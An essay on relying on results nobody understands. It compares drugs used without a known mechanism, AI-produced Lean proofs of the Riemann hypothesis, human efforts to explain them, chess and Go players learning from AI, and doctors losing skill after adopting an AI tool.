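Medicine has relied on unexplained findings for much longer than mathematics has. Surgeons began using general anaesthesia in the 1840s, and Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used it for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since 1949, and how it works is still unclear. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes since the 1950s, and researchers still argue about how it lowers blood sugar. In a British trial published in 1998, overweight patients with diabetes who took metformin were about a third less likely to die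 during the study than those who mainly got advice about diet.

In these cases clinical trials took the place of understanding, and sometimes they worked better. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack often came before sudden death, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. That explanation seemed good enough for many doctors to prescribe the drugs. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A patient would have done better relying on an opaque AI whose findings were tested in a trial than on these experts' explanation.

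Understanding helps most with cases that a trial never reached. In 1960 two Australian doctors described a family in which ten people had died after receiving an anaesthetic. Those who died had an inherited condition in which some anaesthetics make the muscles overheat. If a reaction like this affects one patient in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 patients has an 18% chance of including at least one case. Researchers worked out that the muscles were releasing too much calcium, which helped them find a drug that stops the reaction. Hospitals now keep the drug in the operating theatre, and most patients who have the reaction survive.

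People can rely on an unexplained theorem more safely than on an unexplained drug. A clinical trial supports conclusions about people like those who took part, whereas a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cover every one of the infinitely many cases in its statement. But a missing explanation is a greater loss to researchers in mathematics. A drug does most of its good even if nobody knows how it works, while mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly for its explanation, since hardly any of them doubt that it is true.

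Most sciences are closer to medicine, because they have nothing like Lean. A materials scientist who gets an unexplained recipe from an AI can make the material and measure it, but the measurement won't cover temperatures or impurities that nobody tried.

### What people can still contest

People can dispute much about a result that they can't explain. They can ask whether the formal statement is the one that matters, which assumptions the proof needs, who deserves credit, and why a company used its computing power on that problem. Similarly, patients who know no pharmacology can object that a drug trial measured blood sugar when they cared about staying alive, or that it compared a new drug with a placebo when a good treatment already existed.

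Without an explanation, the reasoning behind a result is much harder to dispute. If an AI-written proof used an unnecessary assumption, nobody would notice that the theorem holds more widely. If a drug's makers claimed that it would also be safe for children, a doctor who didn't know how the drug worked would have to wait for another trial to check the claim.

AI can also help people dispute claims. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Conrad had already spent months working through it. Within about eight hours, Vakil updated his post to say that readers using AI models were reporting problems in the draft. Torres doesn't record how serious the problems are, but no human referee could have read 940 pages of number theory in that time.

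### Catching up

The Riemann proof shows how quickly people can work on an unexplained result when they want to. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and reports that his claim to have 250,000 pages of written proof was a joke. Five days after he released the code, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the original and less than three to read the short version. Nobody could follow a proof at that speed, but people can at least find their way around the short version.

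Shorter code still doesn't amount to an explanation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It presents the argument in terms that number theorists know, but rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Olga Holtz's short paper of 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), moves further from the code. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single estimate, which it leaves unproved. Other groups have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either account in full. A long, readable account written by AI could describe an argument that Lean never checked, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did.

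Mathematicians have needed years to absorb human proofs too. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem anyone had solved before 2026, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took until 2006 to publish full accounts of it. But Perelman understood his own proof and could answer questions about it, while nobody can yet do this for all of Alpöge's proof.

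Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is now being "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Chess also gives some evidence on whether people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas that human games lacked. They kept the ideas that a weaker program could learn from examples, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

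The study was small and had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Research on professional Go gives broader support. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better and more original moves after a program beat the best humans in 2016. Players had a strong reason to learn, since they still had to compete without the program.

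### Falling behind

People who use AI at work often have no such reason. A 2025 study followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres who performed colonoscopies, which use a camera inside the bowel to find growths that could become cancer. The centres had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

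A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the study didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, within a few months the doctors lost some of the skill they would need to notice the tool's mistakes. This is also only one study of one task, so it is weak evidence of how mathematicians will fare.

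The grandmasters and the doctors both worked with a system that could do something better than they could. Schut's team chose ideas that people could learn and found examples to teach them, while the colonoscopy tool only marked suspected polyps. This suggests that whether people catch up with AI mathematics depends a good deal on whether somebody pays for the teaching, so the advisers' proposal to fund explainers matters more than who gets credit. A professor could need two years to explain a result that an AI company announces in a day.

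### Counting explanations in 2029

Mathematicians could find out whether understanding is keeping up by drawing a random sample of 100 results from the October release now and counting how many have been explained in three years. A result would count as explained if a mathematician who had no part in it could teach the proof without AI and say correctly what would go wrong if one of its assumptions failed. A sample of 100 would estimate the true share to within about ten percentage points. Researchers would also need a similar sample of proofs that people wrote in 2023 for comparison, since some of those will also have gone unexplained.

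A low share would not be alarming by itself, because many results deserve no more than a line in a database. It would be worrying if later proofs, computer programs or engineering standards relied heavily on results that nobody had explained. So the same researchers should record how many later results depend on each one in the sample, and how many new doctoral students entered its field. If most of the heavily used results had explanations by 2029 and students were still arriving, Calegari would have been right that the release harmed nobody. If fields emptied wherever AI had solved the famous problems, the Fields Medallists' warning would look justified, and those subjects would need money for teaching before the last people who understood them retired.
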